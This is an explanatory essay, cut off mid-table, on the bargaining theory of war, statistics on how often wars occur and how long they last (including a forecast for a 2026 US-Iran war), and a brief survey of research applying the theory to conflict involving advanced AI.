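# Why wars are rare and usually short, and what that implies for conflict involving advanced AI

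## Why is war a puzzle if both sides could bargain?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Fighting destroys lives, money and often part of what is in dispute, so two rivals could in principle both do better by agreeing to roughly the terms a war would bring. Most disputes between states end without war, and most wars between states end within months. Researchers use the theory to try to explain both facts, and the exceptions, by looking for what kept the two sides from a deal. In recent years they have also applied it to advanced AI, meaning systems that can plan, negotiate and command resources on their own at or above human level. They want to know whether such systems would fight one another or fight people, and whether they would be better than governments at avoiding conflict.

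Most of this work goes back to one article, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon, a political scientist, argued that the usual explanations of war are incomplete. Some scholars say that a leader fought because the expected gains outweighed the expected losses. Others point out that no world government exists to stop states from using force, or that a declining power may want to strike before it grows weaker still. These reasons explain why a state might be tempted to use force, but not why the two sides didn't agree to the likely outcome without fighting. Whatever settlement ends a war, both sides would have been better off reaching it without the losses of war, and they know before the war starts that they will suffer some.

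### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrated the point with two people dividing $100. In a version of this example, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10). This is each side's reservation value, the least it will accept instead of fighting. Any split from 40/60 to 60/40 leaves both sides at least as well off as war would, and both are better off if each gets more than 40.

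This set of splits is the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, because they can share what they save by not fighting. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, then A's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

When one side is stronger, the range of splits that both sides would accept instead of war shifts in its favor but doesn't shrink. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. If A has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 70 to A and 10 to B, so both would accept any split that gives A between 70 and 90. If A holds only half the territory today, it would rather fight than accept the status quo, but B does far better by giving up another 20 and keeping 30 than by fighting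 for an expected 10. Superior strength therefore explains why A gets more, but not why the two sides would fight.

The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes. If two states have little to win from each other, their costs are high in this sense even if neither expects much damage, so the range of settlements both prefer to war is wide.

Fearon needed three assumptions for the result. The sides must accept that some true probability of victory exists, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have had such a preference. And the prize must be divisible. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, lists further simplifications that most of the models share. They treat each side as a single decision-maker without misperceptions, and a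 war as one costly lottery that settles the dispute.

### How hidden strength leads to war

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, something must keep warring parties from agreeing on one. Anything that prevents agreement in this way is called a bargaining friction. The friction theorists have studied most is private information, where one side knows something about its own strength or how much fighting would hurt it that the other side doesn't.

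Suppose that A cannot tell how strong B is. A strong B has even odds of winning, as before, and will accept no less than 40. A weak B would win only 30% of the time, so war is worth 20 to it and it will accept 20. A thinks there is a 0.6 probability that B is weak. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Only two offers make sense. Either kind of B would accept 40, and 20 is the least that a weak B would accept. Anything in between gives a weak B more than it needs and still leads a strong B to fight.

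| A offers B | If B is weak (0.6) | If B is strong (0.4) | Expected value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | 60 |
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, war is worth 40 to A | 64 |

The low offer is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64, compared with a guaranteed 60, so A makes it and accepts a 40% risk of a war it would rather avoid. The low offer is the better choice whenever A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a risk-return trade-off in which a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side making it, and the best compromise usually carries some danger of war.

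A has made no mistake, given what it knows. If it could see B's strength, it would offer 20 to a weak B and 40 to a strong one, would never fight, and would end up with 72 on average. The 8 it loses by not knowing is the expected waste from war, a 40% chance of destroying 20. An outsider with the same information as A could not have predicted the outcome either. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke concluded more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, whether a particular crisis that meets those conditions ends in war is, as far as an observer can tell, a matter of chance.

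It matters what B is hiding. Suppose both sides agree that the odds are even, but only B knows whether fighting would cost it 10 or 30. B's reservation value is again either 40 or 20, so A faces the same gamble, and war can break out even though the two sides agree about their relative strength. This counts against the historian Geoffrey Blainey's well-known claim that wars usually begin when nations disagree about relative strength. But when only costs are hidden, Baliga and Sjöström explain, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, here 50/50, and both sides will prefer it to war whatever B's costs are.

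Peace is harder to guarantee when one side's strength is hidden. In the first example, a mediator could still have found a split acceptable to everyone, because a strong B wants 40 and A, averaging over its uncertainty, expects 52 from a war. But if war costs each side only 5, a strong B insists on 45. A expects to win 62% of the time on average, so war is worth 57 to it. These demands total 102, so no single split of 100 can meet both. The mediator can't solve this by giving a larger share to a B that claims to be strong, because every B would then make that claim. Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in such cases.

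### Why B cannot simply say that it is strong

B can't convince A that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak B that passes for strong gets 40 instead of 20 and so has reason to say the same thing. A knows this and learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proved more generally that if announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs and A doesn't choose at random among its demands, A makes the same demand after any announcement as it would have made without one, so the risk of war doesn't change.

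A signal is informative only if sending it hurts the sender enough that a weak side would not want to copy it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public threats that would damage a leader at home if they proved empty. Unfortunately, the signals that best distinguish resolute sides from bluffers are often those that raise the risk of war, because a resolute side has less to fear from war.

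July 1914 shows how little a verbal warning can achieve. A week before the fighting began, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight. A few days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would be expected to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

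States also have reason to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. According to Fearon, most historians of the war think that the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained in detail how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win.

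A third motive is to deter other rivals. A government that concedes easily in one dispute may lead them to think it has much to lose from fighting, so it may prefer a damaging war to the demands that would follow. Scholars sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

Private information can lead to war in theory, but it is less clear how many wars it explains. Fearon himself noted that if secrets about strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight. He suggested that limits on human reasoning may produce more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do.

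Powell raised a different objection, that missing information cannot fully explain why Britain became willing to fight Hitler. In the standard models, a side that knows exactly what its opponent will accept always concedes that much, so better information should bring peace. But after Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders grew more confident about what kind of opponent they faced and more willing to fight.

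### Promises that nothing enforces, prizes that nobody can split

Part of the rest is explained by the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can force it to keep its word. This can lead to war even when the two sides know everything about each other. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and he had no way to bind himself not to. A power shift, which is an expected change in who would win a war, creates much the same problem because it gives the declining side a reason to fight early instead of accepting the terms a stronger rival will later demand. A large advantage to whoever strikes first also makes peace harder to agree on, since each side must then get more from a deal to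 resist attacking.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle be a separate cause of war, but doubted that it often is. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would sit on the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Even when a prize cannot be split, states can pay each other or add other issues to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. If that fails, states can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

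Powell turned the last idea into a general argument. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. If the throne is worth 100, the odds are even and each side loses 10 by fighting, then war is worth 40 to each side on average, while a coin toss is worth 50. So a deal better than war exists even when the prize can't be divided. It also exists when the sides enjoy gambling, so Fearon didn't need to assume that they don't. But the sides may have no assurance that the loser will respect the toss. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Fearon had given three possible explanations for war, with indivisibility as a weak third. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, which leaves only private information and commitment.

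This argument is convincing as logic but somewhat less so as a description of quarrels over thrones or holy places. Baliga and Sjöström observe that pride and ideology can rule out a coin toss. Fearon made a similar concession about the Spanish throne, where alternating the two candidates each year would have broken so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home. If so, the obstacle comes from politics and belief and has little to do with the throne itself.

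### Blattman's five causes

Fearon deliberately left politics within each state out of his account. He said that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject, and that leaders who escape the costs of war are very important in practice. Christopher Blattman, an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago, includes such leaders in his account. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists his reasons as unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions.

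Fearon's two mechanisms, uncertainty and commitment problems, can cause war even when each side acts as a single rational actor. Blattman said in an interview with E-International Relations that people often call them the rationalist causes of war.

When leaders have unchecked interests, a side does not behave as a single actor, because the person who orders the war is not the one who suffers the harm. In *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (Modern War Institute, 2022), Blattman gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who did not have to weigh the interests of Russian soldiers and citizens when he invaded Ukraine. Elected leaders can have private interests too. In *If wars are so costly, why do we keep fighting them?*, Wong and Woods (2026) mention that President Trump's sons own part of a company that makes drones.

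Indifference to costs is not enough to cause a war, though. If A's ruler feels none of the 10 that a war costs A, A's reservation value rises from 40 to 50 and the bargaining range narrows from 20 to 10. B still wants to avoid its own costs and can offer A enough to prevent war. The range disappears only if the ruler expects the war itself to bring a private benefit worth more than 10, such as a firmer hold on office.

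Misperceptions break the assumption that each side is *rational*. If both sides put their own chances above 60%, each demands more than 50 and no deal satisfies both. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. It counts as misperception when it comes from wishful thinking, but falls under uncertainty when it comes from secrets. Some misperceptions also break the assumption that each side acts as a single mind. Blattman describes a system around Putin in which people were unwilling to bring him bad news, and errors of that sort come from the organisation as much as from the leader.

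Intangible incentives are harder to classify. Someone who wants glory or revenge and knowingly accepts the losses of war to get it can be rational, and a whole society can share the desire. Blattman's example is the Ukrainians' refusal to accept serious limits on their sovereignty when they looked like the weaker side. Such incentives break the assumption that war brings only losses and a chance at the prize. If the fight itself is worth 25 to A, A's reservation value rises to 65, but B will concede at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. When only the leader wants the glory, the assumption that each side is a single actor also fails.

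Blattman argues that the five causes can work together. In his account of Ukraine, unchecked power, uncertainty and the shifting balance between the two countries left so few workable compromises that Putin's ideology and misjudgements could lead him to invade. That is plausible, but the list is difficult to test if a single invasion shows some trace of all five.

### Why AI researchers took up the model

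Very little in Fearon's argument depends on the parties being human. It needs two parties that want the same thing, can hurt each other, and would rather avoid the losses of a fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein used it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* because most conflicts never become wars, a fact that predictions of a clash between AI and people tend to overlook. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws on Fearon and Powell to argue that even machines that understand each other completely can fail to cooperate if neither can make a binding promise. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons to study bargaining failure early. The losses may grow enormously with the power of the parties, and AI may change how firmly agents can commit themselves and how well they can model one another,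 which determine whether a bargain fails. Clifton also adapted Powell's lottery for computers, suggesting that two countries that trust the same war simulator could run it once and give a disputed territory to the winner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines "conflict" more broadly, as any outcome in which parties with partly shared interests miss joint gains, so an exhausted fishery counts as well as a war. Other researchers ask how AI will affect wars between human states. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) traces the growth of that work to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and finds that nearly all of it concerns the great powers. All of this research is subject to Clifton's caution that AI systems, or the people who operate them, may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that no model of a rational agent captures well. If so, misperception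 could matter as much for them as it does for governments.

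## How rare are wars?

Since 1816, a new war between states has begun about once every two years. The Correlates of War project, which keeps the list of wars that political scientists use most, counts 95 up to 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Whether this makes war rare depends on how many wars there could have been.

| Wars counted against | Approximate frequency of war |
|---|---|
| All pairs of states | 1 in 10,000 each year |
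| Pairs that are not neighbours | 1 in 28,000 each year |
| Neighbours | 1 in 600 each year |
| Long-standing rivals | 1 in 100 each year |
| Disputes in which a state threatened or used force | 1 in 26 disputes |

The dataset in *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a chapter of an online course text, has one row for every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 2014, or 918,315 rows. Dividing the 95 wars by this number gives about one war a year for every 10,000 pairs of states. This counts each war once, as if only two states had fought. The figure would be higher if it counted every pair on opposite sides, because a world war involves dozens of such pairs.

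Most of these pairs are far apart. *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict* (Reed and Chiba 2010) studied the years from 1885 to 2000 and treated two states as neighbours if they shared a border or had less than 400 miles of water between them. Neighbours had a 6.3% chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year, about 39 times the 0.16% chance for other pairs. They made up only 4.4% of the sample but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disputes. The paper also cites a finding that two-thirds of full-scale wars since 1816 began between neighbours. If neighbours were about as large a share of all pairs throughout that period, this gives the table's figures of 1 in 600 for neighbours and 1 in 28,000 for other pairs. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) used data from 1816 to 1965 to compare seven conditions thought to make war more likely, and ranked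 being neighbours first.

Rival states fight even more often. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2007) lists fewer than 200 pairs of states whose governments saw each other as threatening enemies, and finds that such rivals were on opposite sides in about three-quarters of wars since 1816. If a rivalry lasts 40 years on average, there is roughly one war for every 100 years of rivalry. This comparison is partly circular, since fighting a war is one reason historians call two states rivals.

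The last row starts from disputes already under way. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. An earlier version had about 2,500 disputes, or 26 for every war. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* would remove 373 of those because they don't meet the project's own criteria, which would lower the figure to about 22 for every war. A larger problem is that seizing a fishing boat can count as a dispute, and many incidents that small were never likely to lead to war.

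### Groups within states

Nobody records the civil conflicts that could have happened but didn't, but James Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin estimated the number of potential conflicts in part of Africa. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) compares recorded outbreaks of ethnic violence between 1960 and 1979 with the number of pairs of ethnic groups that could have fought. In an average year, about 5 in 10,000 of these potential conflicts became violent.

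Civil wars have been much more common than wars between states. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) counts 127 civil wars and 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999. About 2.3 civil wars began in an average year and about 1.85 ended, so the number under way grew to around 25 by 1999, even though new ones did not become more frequent. A count of active conflicts therefore reflects how long wars last as well as how often they start.

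### Conflicts in 2025

The most up-to-date counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which includes much smaller conflicts than the Correlates of War project. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (2023) explains that UCDP includes a conflict if it causes at least 25 deaths in a calendar year.

Governments took part in 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Fifty-seven were within states and eight were between states, also a record. There were two conflicts between states in 2023 and four in 2024, the latter according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026). Thirteen of the 65 conflicts in 2025 were wars, which UCDP defines as causing at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. That was the most since 1992.

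*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett 2026) lists the eight conflicts between states. Five were between countries that share a land border: Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Israel and Syria. In the other three, Israel fought Iran, Israel fought in Yemen, and the United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthis. UCDP treats whoever controls a country's capital as its government, so fighting the Houthis counts as a conflict between states. Missiles, aircraft and warships made these three conflicts possible despite the distances.

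UCDP recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. Roughly 153,000 of these deaths occurred in the 65 conflicts involving governments, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most of the remaining deaths were of civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately, many of them in Sudan.

### Is war declining?

*Is War Disappearing?* explains that the idea that war is in decline combines two claims: wars have become less likely, and they have become less deadly when they happen. The idea's best-known defender is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over the long run. Proponents point out that battle deaths have fallen as a share of the world's population since the Second World War, and that great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War.

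The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed both claims in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted the times two states used force against each other, leaving out cases where only one side did, and divided by the number of pairs that could plausibly have fought. He gave more weight to pairs that were close together or included a great power.

This adjustment matters because there are now many more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so the number of possible pairs of members has grown from 1,275 to 18,528. The same number of wars would now give a rate per pair about 15 times lower, even if no two countries had become more peaceful, because most of the new pairs are distant states with little to do with each other.

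On Braumoeller's measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 apart from the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century. He also found no clear trend in how deadly wars were, measured by either total battle deaths or deaths relative to the populations of the countries fighting. Most wars are small and a few are enormous, so average deaths over several decades depend mainly on whether those decades include an enormous war. This also makes it hard to detect a real fall in the risk of such wars from the few decades since 1945.

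Pinker and Braumoeller could both be right about their own statistics, because deaths per person can fall while countries that are able to fight each other use force about as often as before. The 2025 figures make it harder to argue that war is in general decline, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that every year since 2013 has been more violent than almost any earlier year since the Cold War. But the record number of conflicts includes any with at least 25 deaths, so it doesn't show that there are a record number of large wars. There are also more states now than in 1946, which makes the two periods difficult to compare.

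### Wars between great powers

The case for a real change is stronger for great powers. Stephen Clare, who studies catastrophic risks, calculated how surprising their long peace is. If major wars between great powers happen about twice a century, the risk is 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98<sup>77</sup>, or about 21%, so the long peace could still easily have been luck.

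However, the answer depends heavily on which wars are counted. Between 1815 and 1945, Europe's great powers fought each other in at least six: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. At this higher rate of 4.6 per century, the chance of 77 years without such a war is only about 3%. A list that includes the smaller wars should arguably also include Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953. Counting the peace from then shortens it to 69 years and raises the chance to about 4%, so luck is still a poor explanation.

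These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that one war doesn't affect the chance of another. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Europe's great powers also went about four decades without fighting one another after 1815 and again after 1871, and both periods ended in war.

Before considering the long peace, Clare gave a 65% probability to the view that the risk of war has stayed constant and 35% to the view that something has made peace more durable. After accounting for the 77 years without a major war, he gave 35% to constant risk and 65% to more durable peace. Combining the two views, he estimated about a 45% chance of at least one great-power war before 2100. The estimate rose to 55% when he started with 80% on constant risk, and fell to 35% when he started with 40%. So another great-power war is not a remote possibility, even for someone who thinks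 peace has become more durable.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason the risk of war might have fallen, because they make a war between two countries that have them so destructive. Such wars can still happen. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought a small war in 1999. Democracy can explain little of the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, since only one of them was a democracy.

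### Does rarity mean that bargaining works?

Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Chad, have never had anything to negotiate, so these low frequencies don't show that rivals nearly always find a deal.

Researchers often try to exclude such cases by studying only "politically relevant" pairs, usually those that are neighbours or include a major power. Quackenbush (2006), in *Identifying Opportunity for Conflict*, considers the usual definitions inadequate. *Exploring Operationalizations of Political Relevance* similarly finds that better definitions capture more of the conflicts that happened, but that it is difficult to capture them all. The definitions also work better for wars than for smaller disputes. Any estimate of how often pairs that "could have fought" did so therefore depends on a debatable judgement about which pairs to count.

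Reed and Chiba found that pairs of neighbours had fewer disputes if they traded more or were allied. Among distant states, however, allies had more disputes than other pairs, and heavy trading partners had slightly more. Reed and Chiba suggest that distant countries without trade or an alliance usually have little to fight over. Trade may still discourage two distant countries from fighting, but it is also a sign that they have dealings with each other and so more to quarrel about.

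Reed and Chiba also asked why neighbours fight so much more often than distant states. Differences in trade, alliances, democracy and military strength explained only a minority of the gap, and most of it came from the two groups responding differently to the same conditions. Reed and Chiba treat this as a problem for bargaining theory, which in their version predicts that the groups would respond alike. That seems too strong, because their variables did not include whether the two countries had a territorial claim or anything else to dispute. If neighbours more often do, leaving this out could make them appear to respond differently. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that disputes over territory were generally more likely to lead to war than disputes over policy or over who governs a country.

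Weakness and deterrence are harder to separate from bargaining. A weak state may give way before anyone threatens it, and a nuclear power may leave another alone because war would be disastrous. Both outcomes fit Fearon's model, since each side prefers the result to fighting, but neither requires the two sides to negotiate well, or at all. Two nuclear powers would both prefer such a wide range of settlements to war that even clumsy negotiators should usually reach one.

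The peace between ethnic groups in Africa may have another source. Fearon and Laitin proposed that groups often punish their own members for attacking outsiders, which stops a theft or a killing from becoming a fight between whole communities. This form of cooperation doesn't require the groups to divide a prize.

Militarized disputes are a better test, because at least one side had a complaint and some ability to use force. About 1 in 26 became a war. But the most common outcome is a stalemate, in which neither side gets its way and often no formal agreement follows. The low rate of war is therefore good evidence that governments usually stop short of a large fight, but much weaker evidence that they settle their disagreements.

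### The error of studying only wars

Explaining why wars happen requires comparing them with disputes that ended peacefully. A feature that appears in most wars may be just as common in those disputes, in which case it doesn't explain why some disputes turn into wars.

A historian who studies only wars can't tell whether misjudgement makes war more likely, because that also depends on how often leaders misjudge their opponents in disputes that end without war. Suppose 100 of 2,600 disputes became wars, and leaders misjudged their opponents in 80 of those 100. If they also did so in 2,000 of the other 2,500 disputes, the share is 80% in both groups and misjudgement makes no difference to the risk. If they did so in only 1,500, about 5% of the disputes with a misjudgement became wars, compared with about 2% of the rest. Misjudgement would then more than double the risk, but about 95% of the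 disputes in which it occurred would still have ended without war.

Many of the best-known illustrations of the bargaining theory come from crises that ended in war. The Russo-Japanese War and the crisis of July 1914 show how hidden strength and disbelieved warnings can contribute to a war, but not how often governments hide their strength or ignore warnings without a war following. To find that out, researchers would need to look for the same behavior in crises that ended peacefully.

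Comparing wars with other militarized disputes only partly solves the problem. If a government quietly concedes before its rival makes any threat, the case never enters the dispute data, so the data are weighted toward disputes that earlier bargaining failed to settle. This probably raises the 1 in 26 figure above the rate at which serious disagreements lead to war. The many minor incidents in the data lower the figure, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

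## How quickly do wars end?

Half of the wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 lasted 139 days or less. This median comes from *Durations of wars* (2026), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, which uses the Correlates of War list and gives a mean of 408 days. The shortest war on the list, the 1969 "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador, lasted four days. The longest, the second phase of the Vietnam War, lasted 3,734 days, or just over ten years.

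Political scientists who have compiled their own figures get similar results. *How Initiators End Their Wars?* (Slantchev 2003) found a median length of 5.6 months and a mean of 14 months for 104 wars. Slantchev's 2004 article of the same name dates those wars to between 1816 and 1991. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) puts the median at about four months.

### Why the mean is so much higher

A few wars last a decade, and no war can be short enough to offset them, so the mean duration is higher than the median. Suppose five wars last 1, 3, 5, 7 and 54 months. The median is 5 months and the mean is 14, although four of the five wars last 7 months or less. If the longest war lasted 108 months, the mean would rise to almost 25 months and the median would stay at 5. In the real data, dropping the Vietnam War alone would lower the mean by about 35 days and hardly change the median.

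The figures also depend on what researchers count as a war. Slantchev counts 104 wars up to 1991, while the Correlates of War list has only 95 up to 2007, so the two lists must differ on where one war ends and another begins. The longest war lasts 103 months on one list and about 123 on the other.

Truces make it especially hard to measure how long wars last. Abroad Review's *how do wars end* counts 52 wars between states from 1946 to 2023 but 72 endings, and fighting resumed after 18 of those endings. Counting each resumption as a new war gives more wars, and shorter ones, than treating the truce as a pause. The Correlates of War files give some wars a second start date, according to *Correlates of War Inter-State War Data (v. 4.0)*, the documentation for the software package peacesciencer. The blog's calculation uses only the first start and the first end, so if a truce stopped the fighting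 for every country in a war, the war is counted as ending then, even if fighting began again.

The measured length of wars also depends on the minimum number of deaths a conflict must cause to be counted. Many clashes too small for the Correlates of War list are brief, so adding them would probably lower the median. But a low threshold, like the Uppsala program's 25 deaths a year, can also make conflicts look longer, because a border conflict with occasional shooting can stay on the list for decades. *How Does It End?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Uppsala's data since 1946 and finds that 26% of interstate wars ended within 30 days and another 25% within a year. The rest lasted more than a decade on average, with sporadic clashes. That implies an overall mean of about five years, several times the Correlates of War figure. But on both lists, at least half of the wars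 between states ended within a year.

### A forecast for the war with Iran

On 13 May 2026, 74 days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, freerangestats.info used these data to estimate how long the war would last. The only fact the method uses about this war is its age. About 67% of past wars lasted beyond day 74, and half of those lasted beyond day 261, so the median forecast is 261 days. The middle 80% of the wars that lasted beyond day 74 ended between day 95 and day 1,752, which gives the forecast's 80% interval.

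| Share of wars reaching day 74 that end by this point | Total length | Date for the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 days | 3 June 2026 |
| 50% | 261 days | 16 November 2026 |
| 80% | 1,141 days | 14 April 2029 |
| 90% | 1,752 days | 16 December 2030 |

A war that has just begun has a median expected length of 139 days. One that has already lasted 74 days has a median of another 187 days remaining. The expected remaining time is longer because the shortest wars have already ended by then, so a war that is still going is more likely to be one of the long ones.

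A ceasefire began in Iran on 8 April, before the blog made its forecast, but the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. The blog counted the war as ongoing because a blockade is an act of war. On 17 June, day 109, President Trump signed an agreement with Iran meant to end the war. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

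The truce collapsed in early July. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to keep talking, as CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026) reported. In October the two governments were negotiating indirectly over a seven-day ceasefire, while Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked four more ships near the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *U.S. reduces troop footprint in Mideast as indirect talks with Iran continue*.

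The median date of 16 November passed without a settlement. Two days later, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described the talks as frozen. In early December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. It also reported that American forces were still enforcing the blockade and had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week. On 7 December, day 282, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, but they had not returned to the intense fighting of the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026).

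The war has now outlasted the median forecast, as half of the wars that reach day 74 do. It is also well inside the 80% interval, but this is weak evidence for the method because the interval runs from June 2026 to the end of 2030. The same figures imply that 40% of wars that pass day 261 last more than 1,141 days, which for this war would mean fighting into April 2029. The 40% is a rough estimate because only about 13 past wars lasted that long.

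The result also depends on what counts as an ending. If the ceasefire of 8 April ended the Iran war, the war lasted 39 days and was over before the blog made its forecast. If the June agreement ended it, the war lasted 109 days, and a second war that began in July had lasted five months by early December. The blog keeps counting through the truces in Iran but stops counting at some truces in past wars, which may make the Iran war look longer by comparison than it is.

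More information about the two sides would narrow the forecast, but perhaps not by much. Slantchev used a model to estimate the length of the 104 wars from facts known before the fighting, such as the terrain and the balance of forces. The median error was 3.8 months, which is large when the median war lasts 5.6 months. The model did worst on the longest wars, and its highest estimate was 52 months, half the length of the longest war in the data.

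Weisiger gives examples of wars that looked alike at first but turned out very differently. In 1866 Prussia and Austria fought over who would dominate Germany, and the war ended in less than two months. In 1914 Austria attacked Serbia to dominate the South Slavs, and the war lasted more than four years. The 1866 war could also have spread, since Bismarck worried that France or Russia might join on Austria's side.

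### Are wars getting longer?

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have convinced some commentators that long wars are back. In *The here and now of a 'forever war' period*, Chaulia (August 2026) wrote that drawn-out wars between countries were increasing at an alarming rate.

The war in Ukraine is unusually long. It reached day 1,461 on its fourth anniversary in February 2026, according to Russia Matters' *Why an Unjust Peace Is Better Than More War in Ukraine* (2026), and had passed 1,600 days without a settlement when Chaulia wrote. The blog's figures imply that about 87% of past interstate wars ended within 1,141 days and 93% within 1,752, so the war in Ukraine has lasted longer than roughly nine in ten of them.

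Russia Matters suggests that the war in Ukraine could last many more years, because major Russian and American wars since the Second World War have lasted over a decade. That comparison gives a much gloomier forecast than the full list of interstate wars. But several of the longest of these Russian and American wars, including those in Afghanistan, may not be a good guide to Ukraine, because they were largely fought against insurgents, who can hide and regroup in ways that a regular army defending a front line cannot.

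A plot on freerangestats.info of each war's length against its starting date shows no clear increase or decrease over two centuries. It doesn't show whether wars have become longer in the past few years, because the Correlates of War list it uses stops in 2007 (Correlates of War, *COW War Data, 1816*).

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that the 38 interstate wars since 1946 lasted 2.1 years on average, almost twice the blog's mean for the whole period. This is weak evidence that wars have become longer. With so few wars, a single long one can noticeably raise the average, and Vietnam alone adds about three months. The unit of measurement could matter even more, because a dataset that records only the years in which a war took place would count the four-day Football War as a full year.

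Some recent wars have also been very short. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought for about four days and Israel and Iran for twelve, although clashes this brief may not reach 1,000 battle deaths. Such wars soon drop out of the news, while long ones stay in it. Suppose ten wars begin in a decade, nine lasting a month each and one lasting all ten years. On any given day in that decade, the long war will be under way and usually none of the others will be. A list of current wars therefore makes wars look longer than they usually are, even if the length of wars hasn't changed.

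### Long wars cause most of the deaths

Most interstate wars are short, but most battle deaths happen in long ones. Weisiger sorted the interstate wars of the past two centuries by whether they lasted more than a year and how fast soldiers died.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year, low death rate | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Under a year, high death rate | 29% | 3% | Russo-Finnish War, Persian Gulf War |
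| Over a year, low death rate | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish War |
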